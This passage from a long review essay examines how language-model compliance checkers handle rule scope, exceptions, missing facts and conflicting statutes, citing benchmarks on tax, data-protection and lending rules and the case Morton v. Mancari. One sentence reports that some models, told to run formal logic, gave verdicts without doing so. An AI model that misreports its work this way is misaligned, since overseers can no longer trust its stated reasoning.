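Better search would help only with finding the rule. Most published scores combine all three kinds of error, so it is hard to tell how well checkers handle scope.

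### From documents to a verdict

A typical checker searches for relevant text, gives it to a language model along with the rule or the case, and asks for a verdict. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) describe one they tried out at a large accounting and consulting firm. It starts with questions that people have drawn from regulations, such as whether a company assigns roles for handling security incidents. For each question, it finds the most similar passages in the company's documents, and the model answers "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence".

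The compliance checker built by Roman and colleagues has no "not applicable" answer. Its final version counts "no evidence" as a failure, because a company that follows a rule can usually produce a document that shows it. Their percentages imply that, with GPT-4, this version caught 64 of 75 failures and wrongly reported 25 more. Counting missing evidence as a failure is reasonable if someone has already removed the questions that do not concern the company. Otherwise, a firm without a factory would fail the question about factory safety plans.

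Searching for similar text can also miss the passages that limit when a rule applies. *GraphCompliance* (2025) points out that a provision's meaning may depend on definitions, exceptions and cross-references, and that similarity alone does not collect them all. For example, the seat limit might be in a definition of "restaurant" that never mentions menus or allergens.

In *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) tested their system, which reads a description of a medical device, searches for Chinese and American standards, and labels them as mandatory, recommended or not applicable. They scored the search and the labelling separately. For 87% of 105 devices, the top five search results included at least one correct standard. The system gave 71% of the correct standards the right label.

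The second figure is weak evidence about scope. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the evaluation program could fall back on labels from the answer key. The prompt also told the model to treat the word "shall" as a sign that a standard is mandatory, but that word doesn't show which devices the standard covers. A standard for hip implants may use "shall" throughout and still not apply to a thermometer.

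Models can also be strong at finding violations but weak at naming the rules broken, or the reverse, according to *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025).

### Changing the rule while keeping the facts

If a checker reads the rule, its verdict should sometimes change when the rule does. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on 3,946 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering and the policies of online platforms. They kept the facts of each case and altered the rule in three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not". (They could reverse only rules that contained "must" or "shall".)

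They used two measures. Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS) is the share of verdicts that change when the rule changes. The other, ICS-delta, looks inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. Sadhu and colleagues found the direction in these numbers that best separates compliant from non-compliant cases, and measured how far each case lies along it. ICS-delta is the distance a case moves when the rule changes:

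ICS-delta = |position with the original rule − position with the altered rule|

Suppose a clinic emails a patient's test results to a stranger, and the rule requires clinics to protect health records. The model's verdict is "non-compliant". The verdict stays the same when the rule is deleted or replaced with one about registering cryptocurrency exchanges, but becomes "compliant" when the rule is reversed. One of three verdicts changed, so OCS for this case is 1/3. If deleting the rule moves the case's score from −4.0 to −3.5, ICS-delta is 0.5, about 11% of the average distance from zero in Llama 3.1 8B (4.56).

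The results for the five models were:

| Model | Correct with the rule | Correct without it | Changed when deleted | Changed when swapped | Changed when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
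| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

In the four general-purpose models, ICS-delta averaged between 13% and 23% of the usual distance from zero, so the altered rules made little difference along this direction either. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content that Sadhu and colleagues adapted to the task, answered "compliant" almost every time.

The swapped rules come closest to testing whether a model recognises that a rule does not apply. The prompt allowed only "compliant" or "non-compliant". A clinic that leaks test results has not broken a rule about cryptocurrency exchanges, so "compliant" is the better answer, and a "non-compliant" verdict should change. If the clinic had behaved properly, the verdict should stay "compliant". About half the cases were violations, so a checker that always recognised an irrelevant rule would have changed about half its verdicts.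 The general-purpose models changed 8% to 12%, which means they kept most of their "non-compliant" verdicts after the relevant rule was replaced.

One reason is that the facts alone often reveal the answer. Sending medical results to a stranger, for example, sounds wrong whatever the rule. The models were almost as accurate without any rule.

Sadhu and colleagues then looked only at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. There were between 94 and 187 such cases for each general-purpose model. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts. They conclude that models respond to the rule much more when the case depends on it. However, part of that result comes from how they selected the cases, because a swap also removes the original rule, and they had picked cases in which removing it changed the verdict. Only Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdicts clearly more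 often than chance would predict.

The results may not carry over to current systems. All five models date from 2024, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. The prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the words that limited its scope. The results also depend on the task. Llama 3.3 70B changed 32% of its verdicts when it judged statements about contracts.

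### Asking about scope first

A checker can also test whether a law applies before testing whether anyone broke it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *ContextLens*. A model answers small questions about a case, and a conventional program combines the answers into "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable". They tested the system on two EU laws, the AI Act and the GDPR, which covers data protection. Of the 600 AI Act cases, 211 fall outside the Act.

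Whether the AI Act applies depends largely on categories. For example, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer" and may have duties under the Act, while someone who uses the same system for a private, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. ContextLens first asks the model whether the case involves an AI system. If it does, the model answers ten multiple-choice questions about matters such as the organisation's role and whether the system is in a high-risk category. The program then follows the answers to a result, as in a flow chart.

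The table shows the percentage of cases that four of the models got right:

| Model | AI Act: asked directly | AI Act: ContextLens | GDPR: asked directly | GDPR: ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |

Li and colleagues do not report accuracy for the 211 inapplicable cases alone, but the overall figures set a minimum. With ContextLens, GPT-4o-mini made about 71 errors on the AI Act, so even if all of them were on inapplicable cases, it got about two-thirds of those cases right. When asked directly, it made about 173 errors, so the minimum is only 18%. The scope questions may have helped a great deal with these cases, but the published scores do not prove it.

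The gain on the AI Act may also be larger than it would be in practice. ContextLens takes its questions from an online tool that helps companies work out their duties under the Act. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), who used the same benchmark for their own system, report that the benchmark's invented cases come from official compliance toolkits. If the AI Act cases came from a similar questionnaire, ContextLens used the questions that had determined the right answers, an advantage it would rarely have with real cases.

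The GDPR cases cannot test scope because the law applies to all of them. Asking whether it applies can only lower the score. A program that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time.

The GDPR cases do test how ContextLens ranks provisions. The articles on scope come first, followed by special conditions, ordinary provisions and general principles. A higher level overrides a lower one. Suppose a running club keeps its members' addresses to post them the magazine they have paid for. Article 6, an ordinary provision, allows this because the club needs the addresses to fulfil a contract. The club also records which members have heart conditions. Article 9, a special condition, forbids the use of health data unless one of its own exceptions applies. If none does, the "prohibited" from Article 9 overrides any "permitted" from Article 6.

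Lawyers disagree about this ranking, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Some hold that the club must satisfy both articles. The difference would matter if a member had written publicly about his heart condition. His writing would lift the ban in Article 9, and ContextLens would let that result prevail over Article 6. Under the other view, the club would still need one of the grounds in Article 6, and a member's public writing is not one of them.

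### Applying and complying

Code-as-Auditor, the system that Kim and colleagues built, checks separately whether each provision applies and whether someone complied with it. GPT-5 translates each provision into a short program with a condition for each question. The system reports a violation only if the provision applies and the person did not comply. To connect the program to a case, a model answers questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen identified these as the four dimensions in which a rule can be limited.

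In the paper's main example, a Korean agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details on its website until 20 October 2021. Under Article 26(2) of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, people must be able to look up such arrangements at any time. When a model judged the case directly, it approved the disclosure because the agency had published the details, and overlooked the 16 months when they were unavailable. Code-as-Auditor found the violation because it checked the timing separately.

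Article 26(2) covered the agency throughout, so the model's mistake was to overlook part of what the rule required, not to misjudge whether it applied. But a model that overlooks "at any time" in a duty could also overlook "from 1 July" in a rule's scope.

GPT-5 made different errors in two other cases. In one, an organisation had to notify people of a data leak "without delay". GPT-5 accepted a notice sent soon after an investigation ended, although the police had told the organisation about the leak four months earlier. In the other, the facts read like an ordinary data leak, and GPT-5 considered the security rules but failed to find a separate ban on processing national identity numbers.

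Kim and colleagues tested whether systems could name the articles that someone had violated. For Korean law they used 406 decisions of the country's data protection commission. These are the F1 scores:

| Law | Model asked directly | Best other method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GDPR | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Korean data protection law | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

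The direct method's main fault was reporting too many false violations. It found 88% of the violations in the Korean cases, but its F1 score implies that only about 18% of the violations it reported were real. For Code-as-Auditor, the figures are 80% and about 42%. A checker that ignores scope would report many false violations, but so would one that misjudges the facts, and the scores do not distinguish between these errors. When Kim and colleagues removed the program's structure, the Korean score fell by 31 points out of 100. That structure also handles links between provisions, so the fall does not measure the value of the applicability condition alone.

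All these scores come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that judged the facts in every method. Stronger models may need less help. On a test about telemarketing rules, GPT-5 scored 90.7% by itself and Code-as-Auditor scored 92.0%.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose nobody has recorded how many seats the café has. A checker that works like Code-as-Auditor cannot establish that the allergen rule applies, so it reports no violation. One that works like CTRAG counts the missing seat count as a failure. ContextLens also treats a use of data as prohibited if it cannot confirm any lawful ground for it.

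Kim and colleagues justify their choice by the burden of proof, while Li and colleagues argue that wrongly permitting a violation does more harm than a false alarm. The law may not allow either choice as a general policy, because the approach in *Cunningham* would require a checker to use one default for the rule and the opposite default for its exemptions.

Missing facts are common. The models that Li and colleagues examined marked an average of five to seven points as unknown in each case. In one case, Microsoft told all its users about changes to its privacy policy that did not reduce their rights. The benchmark's answer is "permitted", but ContextLens returned "prohibited" because Gemini 2.5 Flash could not confirm that users had consented or that a contract made the data use necessary. Li and colleagues concede that Gemini's assessment may be reasonable, because the description leaves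 so much out.

### A trial at a bank

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports a small test on real documents. During an internship at Erste Bank in Austria, Voboril used Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules. The model recorded separately what each rule requires, when it applies and what it exempts. It then checked 11 loan applications against every rule, for a total of 396 checks.

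The bank uses "policy exception" to mean a departure from its lending policy, such as a loan with too little collateral, rather than a case that a rule does not cover. The bank may allow the departure, but staff have to document it.

Staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the checker marked 11. It recognised a twelfth but labelled the rule "compliant" because the application had already disclosed the departure. It missed the thirteenth, which was that the new loan had no covenants (promises such as keeping debt below a certain level). The application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they covered.

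The checker labelled 290 of the 396 checks "compliant", a label that also covers rules that did not apply, so the results do not show how often it correctly decided whether a rule applied. In one encouraging example, the bank required a full environmental and social questionnaire from smaller companies with a turnover above a threshold, and a simpler risk chart from those below it. The checker read the company's turnover, concluded that the company did not need the questionnaire, and correctly reported that the chart was missing.

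The checker also reported some violations that did not exist. Voboril gives no error rate, because an expert reviewed only selected findings. The checker marked 25 results "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to another document that it could not open.

Before extracting the rules, the model had to discard paragraphs addressed to someone else, such as instructions to committees on approving loans. In each of five runs, it kept all 16 rules that an expert considered critical. A similar filter did worse in *BMMS* (2026), where a panel of models selected obligations that bind an AI system. A human expert agreed with 23 of 30 selections and thought 11 of 30 rejected obligations also qualified.

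### Exceptions and conflicting provisions

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a compliance checker two valid provisions that lead to opposite results and scores which one it follows. Li and colleagues explicitly leave out conflicts between regulations. The closest evidence comes from policies that state which rule overrides another, and from attempts to detect conflicts but not resolve them.

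*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a policy the chatbot was supposed to follow. The model must list every rule the chatbot broke. At the first of three levels, the rules are independent. The second level adds exceptions that override other rules, and conditions that make them stricter. The third expresses the same kind of policy in invented terms.

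GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7%. A single mistake makes a list wrong, and a second-level policy has about 29 rules, so these figures understate the models' accuracy on individual rules. They also depend on a highly accurate answer key. Other models set the answers by majority vote, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the answers they checked. If 2% of the answers were wrong, a perfect checker would match the whole list at the second level only about 56% of the time.

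At the first level, models often matched keywords without checking the rule's scope or who had made a statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes blamed the chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else. At the second level, exceptions caused most of the errors for most models. A typical mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

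When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time and gave it the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, the share of perfect lists at the second level rose to 51.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in matching exceptions to rules, which ordinary search leaves to the model.

Finding a conflict that nobody has pointed out is harder. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicts in documents that set out how AI models should behave. Two rules counted as a conflict if they had the same authority and some situation made it impossible to follow both. A model given a simple request reported 16 conflicts, none of them real. A method that extracted the rules, linked related ones and checked those for conflicts reported 13, five of them real.

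A test on US tax law had a similar result. Section 121, the provision on home sales, is unclear about whether some couples who qualify only in part share one joint tax-free limit or add up two individual ones. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o suggested several conflicts when asked to look for them. One answer came close to identifying this conflict but never cited the paragraph on individual limits, so it missed one side.

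## Does it help to translate the law into a program?

A solver applies every relevant exception in its rules, but someone has to write those rules first. Language models can now do some of that work. Researchers have compared three arrangements. In a direct answer, the model reads the law and the facts and decides the case itself. In full translation, the model turns both into code and a solver calculates the result. With expert-written rules, experts encode the law once and the model translates only the facts.

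### One rule, three arrangements

Suppose a town charges owners 60 a year for each dog but exempts dogs that are under six months old on 1 January. Rosa's dog Bruno was born on 20 September 2025. He is seven months old when she pays the 2026 tax in May, but he was only three months old on 1 January, so she owes nothing. In simplified notation, a program for her case has three rules and one fact:

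- tax(Dog) = 0 if exempt(Dog)
- tax(Dog) = 60 if not exempt(Dog)
- exempt(Dog) if age on 1 January(Dog) < 6 months
- age on 1 January(Bruno) = 3 months

| Arrangement | What the model writes | What calculates the tax | A mistake that would cost Rosa 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Rosa owes nothing", usually with reasons | The model | It overlooks the exemption |
| Full translation | All four lines | The solver | It writes the exemption for dogs under six months on the day of payment |
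| Expert-written rules | The last line | The solver | It enters Bruno's age in May as his age on 1 January |

If the model leaves out a bracket in the code, the program may fail to run, but if it writes the wrong date into the exemption, the program runs normally and returns the wrong tax.

### Right, wrong and refused

The standard test for comparing these arrangements is SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published in 2020. It has nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. In 276 of the cases, the task is to decide whether a statement about the law is true, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The creators translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and a solver can answer every case from those translations. OpenAI used SARA to demonstrate GPT-4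 at its launch. Servantez and colleagues point out that writing each case by hand limits the test to a few hundred fixed examples.

Jurayj and colleagues ran all three arrangements on the 100 cases that ask for an amount. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. The system refused to answer if a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds. These are the numbers of right, wrong and refused answers:

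| Model | Direct answer | Full translation | Expert-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

Full translation reduced wrong answers for all five models, but it also reduced right answers for four of them. Much of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions. GPT-5's programs answered 66 cases and got 20% of those wrong, not much better than the 24% it got wrong when it answered directly. Only o3 became much more reliable, as its share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 17%.

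A system can also refuse to answer without using a solver. Jurayj and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for two direct answers and accepted them only if they agreed. With this method it got 66 right and 12 wrong and refused 22. That is far more right answers than the model's programs gave, and only two more wrong ones.

Expert-written rules helped most of the models a great deal, especially the two that do not reason at length before answering, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to work through a calculation, which is a different skill from copying facts into a fixed format. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the rules alone, because in this setup the model also received five similar cases with their correct translations.

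### What mistakes cost

A wrong answer can be off by one dollar or by a hundred thousand. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated what each system's mistakes would cost a company that offered tax advice and paid for its own errors:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the tax due, whichever is greater, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
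- If it refuses, the cost is $270, which is what an average American spends on filing a return.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

Suppose someone owes $40,000. An answer of $42,000 costs $2,000. An answer of $30,000 also costs $2,000, which is 20% of the $10,000 shortfall. An answer of $37,000 costs nothing.

The average over the 100 cases is the break-even price, the lowest fee at which the company would not lose money. For GPT-5 it was $299 with direct answers, $123 with full translation and $16 with expert-written rules. For o3, a few very large errors raised the price of direct answers to $6,432, compared with $47 for full translation. GPT-4.1 with expert-written rules got one more case right than GPT-5, but its price was $248 because its mistakes were larger. Accepting its answer only when two runs agreed lowered the price to $40.

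These prices are rough. The uncertainty on GPT-5's $299 is almost as large as the figure. The formula also leaves out the cost of having experts encode the law, which a company could recover only by spreading it over many customers.

### Familiar cases and altered ones

SARA has been on the internet since 2020, so a model may have seen its cases in training. In May 2026, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tried to measure this by showing models an original case among reworded versions and asking which was the original. Because models favour certain positions in a list, they put the original where the model seldom looked and corrected for chance:

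κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here p is how often the model picks the original, and e is how often it picks that position anyway. A model that picks the original 80% of the time in a position it otherwise picks 10% of the time has a κ of about 0.78. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.90, GPT-5.2 between 0.64 and 0.73 depending on the setting and the estimate, and GPT-4.1 between 0.31 and 0.37. Models that recognised more of SARA also tended to be better at answering its questions directly, but most were newer and could be better for other reasons.

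Altering the cases gives a clearer test. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed figures in the cases, in the statute, or in both, and compared direct answers with expert-written rules. These are average percentages of right answers, calculated from the scores of all twelve models:

| Question and arrangement | Original | Cases changed | Statute changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount owed: direct | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
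| Amount owed: expert-written rules | 83 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Is this figure right?: direct | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| Is this figure right?: expert-written rules | 94 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that familiarity inflates the scores of models that answer directly, and that solvers hold up better. The results on yes-or-no questions support this. GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% when the figures in both the cases and the statute changed, while its score with expert-written rules stayed at 95%. The evidence is weaker for the amounts owed. Changing only the cases, or only the statute, lowered direct and solver scores about equally, and the solver pulled ahead only when both changed.

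The test also favours the solver because, as in the Aethis engine's spacecraft test, the answer key comes from running the same encoded rules that the solver uses. If a changed figure in the statute's text did not match the one in the code, the direct answer would be marked wrong and the solver's right. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked the new rules by hand, which makes such a mismatch less likely.

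On questions that involve no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, all twelve models scored higher when they answered directly (83% to 92%) than with expert-written rules (76% to 81%). These questions are the closest in SARA to deciding whether a rule applies. Rewording the cases hardly changed the scores, but the correct answers stayed the same, so remembering those answers could still have helped the models.

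### Beyond tax

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) extends the comparison to 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. It compares direct answers with full translation into a program, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

The published scores come from a small set of hard tasks. The table shows accuracy for amounts and, for yes-or-no questions, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. A coin toss would get an average of about 50.

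| Task | GPT-5.1: direct | GPT-5.1: code | GPT-5.1: code, with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5: direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: code | Claude Sonnet 4.5: code, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
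| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

For baggage fees and housing law, code with worked examples beat direct answers in all eight general-purpose models. For yes-or-no questions about tax, direct answers did best in seven of the eight. No method was consistently best on the remaining tasks.

Dou and colleagues chose the hard tasks from those on which at least one of six attempts to write a program had failed. They did not consider whether direct answers had failed, so the set is biased against code. It is also small, with only 28 immigration cases, and some scores seem to reflect formatting problems. An F1 score of 7.2 on yes-or-no questions would mean Claude was wrong almost every time, but unreadable answers also count as wrong.

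*DAR*, a later paper from the same group (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the setup matters. In it, the model could use ordinary software tools to search a file containing the statute. On the hard tax amounts, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 30% to 60% and GPT-5.1's from 54% to 69%. But GPT-5.1's starting score of 54% was for direct answers, for which the April paper had reported 16%. The 54% is also higher than any score for code on these tasks in the April paper's main comparison, so that comparison is weak evidence about which arrangement suits tax calculations.

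A model can also use the tools to run small programs for its arithmetic without translating the whole statute. Most of the smaller models did worse on the tax amounts with this access. Some of their failures came from exceeding a ten-minute limit.

### Which mistakes the programs contain

Dou, Brena and colleagues examined the hard tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 wrote a wrong program every time. In housing law, at least 93% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In immigration appeals, the share was 43% with worked examples and 77% without. For tax amounts, the most common error was getting a fact wrong, such as a person's filing status. For baggage fees, it was an arithmetic error. Ordinary programming errors were common only in immigration appeals.

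A solver runs whatever rule it receives, so it cannot correct the choice of a wrong rule, and it may run a rule that is missing one of its limits. DeonticBench's own reference programs contain an example of a missing limit. One task is to decide whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, given two provisions. The first gives several kinds of court power over these cases. The second makes the municipal court a proper place to start only "in districts where the district court is not operative". The printed program records that municipal courts can hear the cases, omits the limit on districts, and outputs "yes". That answer may be wrong for a tenant in a district with a working district court.

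The program still passed the benchmark's main check because it ran and gave the expected answer. People reviewed only a sample of the programs.

The effect of such a mistake depends on whether the program is reused. In DeonticBench, the model writes a new program for every case, so it might include the limit in one and leave it out of the next, even though the solver is consistent. If experts write the rules once, the same facts always produce the same result, but any mistake is also repeated. If the town's programmers had measured a dog's age on the day of payment, every owner of a puppy born in autumn would get a wrong bill each spring. One complaint could lead someone to the faulty line, and correcting it would fix all the bills.

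### "Unless" clauses

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives exceptions special treatment. A language model picks the relevant rules and writes them in ErgoAI, a logic language in which one rule can override another, much as in defeasible logic. A solver runs the program, and the language model then receives both the program and its results and gives the final verdict.

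The test of exceptions used statements from existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had rewritten in the form "rule unless exception". One reads, in essence, "Alice bears a relationship to Bob under this section unless Bob is Charlie's brother." The model being tested had to classify each statement as supported by the law and facts, contradicted by them or left open.

On these statements the system beat the best ordinary prompting method by up to 5.5 percentage points, but on contracts it did 0.8 points worse. The gain on plain "if ... then" statements was larger, at up to 13.2 points, so the extra logic helped less with exceptions, even though they were the reason for choosing ErgoAI. The six models tested were no newer than o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and stronger models may gain less.

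Two design features make the result harder to interpret. The benchmark treats an "unless" statement as contradicted when its exception is true. But "the shop is open unless it is Sunday" is not false on a Sunday, so a model could reasonably disagree with the label. The system also deletes any line of code that does not run. If that line contains the exception, only the general rule remains. Nananukul and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can lose important information, so they show the model all the remaining code as well as the solver's answers.

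### Terms that no formula settles

Tax law suits these methods unusually well. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), which describes a system for Dutch insolvency law, says this is because tax law relies on calculation and has fewer vague terms. In the insolvency system, a solver controls the overall analysis, and language models interpret vague terms by comparing the facts with earlier court decisions.

In an immigration case from DeonticBench, a program has to apply such a term on its own. A company posted a bond promising to bring a foreign national to the authorities on request, then failed to do so. It loses the bond only if the violation was "substantial", which depends on how serious and how deliberate it was, whether the company acted in good faith, and what it did to comply. The reference program treats the violation as substantial whenever the person does not appear. This fixed rule gives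 the right result here, but it ignores those factors and would treat a missed flight like a deliberate refusal.

Solvers also have trouble when a conclusion depends on something the contract doesn't state. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked whether clauses from real confidentiality agreements supported various statements. Suppose a clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Most readers would probably conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

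Wang and colleagues relabelled the examples by this strict standard, which should favour a solver. Even so, four of the five models were less accurate with the solver than when asked directly. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 68% alone and 45% with the solver, which often had too little information because the translation left out an assumption. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 63% to 75%.

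All five models did better when they judged their own translation than when the solver judged it, and Claude reached 83%. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, though, asking the model directly was still more accurate. The prompt told them to run the logic, but they sometimes reported a verdict without doing so. In those cases, the formal version an auditor would read did not produce the answer.

### What the strongest models gain

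Most of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and others in October on complete US tax returns for 2025. The models either filled in each return directly or translated the official forms and instructions into one program, line by line, for use on every return. These are the percentages of returns with no mistakes:

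| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, after test runs and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | Not reported | 62.5 | 95 |

The last column shows the results after the models saw what happened when their programs ran and revised them. Han and colleagues also tried their own method, which compares each line with returns from existing tax software and rewrites only the faulty lines. It did as well as ordinary revision for GPT-6 but worse for the other three models in the table.

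Judging by the percentages, the direct answers seem to cover about 50 returns and the programs about 40, so the comparison may not use exactly the same cases. That difference could not explain a gap as large as GPT-6's. On SARA's short problems, by contrast, Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that expert-written rules raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 80% to 83%. The solver's advantage in accuracy has therefore become small on short calculations but remains large on long ones, where a return can have hundreds of entries and one error makes the result wrong.

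Unlike Jurayj and colleagues' best system, these programs do not require experts to write every rule, but they do require test cases with reliable answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that passing a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct for every taxpayer.

The solver's other advantages, consistent results and a calculation that an official can inspect, do not depend on how strong the model is.

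The models also did not have to decide which version of the law applied, because officials had already turned the statutes into tax forms for one country and one year. One line of the generated code limits the deduction for state and local taxes to $40,000 and reduces that limit for people with incomes above $500,000. Congress set this limit in 2025, so the program would calculate the deduction on a 2024 return under the wrong law and give no warning.

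## When two valid rules conflict

Courts have no fixed procedure for deciding which of two rules is more specific or which priority maxim to try first. They look at what each rule is for and whether its makers meant it to displace the other, and sometimes they conclude that the rules do not conflict.

### An old preference and a new ban

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) concerned jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency responsible for relations with Native American tribes. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 gave qualified Indians preference when the Bureau filled vacancies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972 banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. The preference does not appear in the 1972 Act's legislative history.

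In June 1972 the Bureau extended the preference from hiring to promotions. Non-Indian employees in Albuquerque sued, arguing that the most recent law should apply and that the 1972 Act had therefore implicitly repealed the preference. The trial court agreed and ordered the Bureau to stop. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

Most of its reasons concerned what Congress had intended:

- An earlier civil rights law, from 1964, let tribes and businesses on or near reservations prefer Indian workers. Congress extended that law to federal agencies in 1972 and left those exemptions in place.
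- Three months after passing the 1972 Act, Congress created two new preferences for Indians, in programmes that trained teachers of Indian children.
- Presidents had banned discrimination in federal jobs by executive order for years, and the preference had coexisted with those bans. The 1972 Act largely turned them into a statute with better enforcement.

The Court also relied on a long-standing presumption against repeal by implication. Without evidence that Congress meant to repeal a law, a later statute repeals it only if the two cannot be reconciled. The Court thought these two could be reconciled, and called their conflict "more apparent than real".

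The Court turned to specificity only after that. The preference covered one narrow situation and the ban was general, and a specific statute prevails over a general one "regardless of the priority of enactment". But the Court limited this rule to cases with no clear intention otherwise, so a program could not apply it by comparing specificity alone. Suppose Congress had abolished the tribal exemptions in 1972 and created no new preferences. Each statute would have been as old and as specific as before, but the argument for repeal would have been much stronger.

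The employees also argued that the preference violated the Constitution. The Constitution outranks any statute, so the Court could not reject this argument on the ground that the preference was the more specific rule. It rejected the argument because it regarded the preference as political and not racial, since the preference applied only to members of federally recognised tribes and so excluded many people of Indian descent. The Court compared the preference to the requirement that senators live in the state they represent. It added that exempting Indians from all civil service examinations would raise a harder question.

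The later statute is often also the more specific one. A Justice Department opinion on subsidised housing cites *Mancari* alongside *Fullilove v. Klutznick* (1980), in which a later, specific preference prevailed over an earlier, general ban on discrimination. Always choosing the later statute would give the right result in *Fullilove* but not in *Mancari*, where the earlier, more specific statute prevailed.

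Ilse's claim could raise the same problem. Suppose Sudland's parliament had enacted a new Civil Code in 2021, after the Consumer Sales Act, and the Code set a one-year liability period for every sale. Under the approach in *Mancari*, Ilse would still have the Act's three years. If the Code had expressly replaced all other liability periods, she would have only one year.

### When neither rule is more specific

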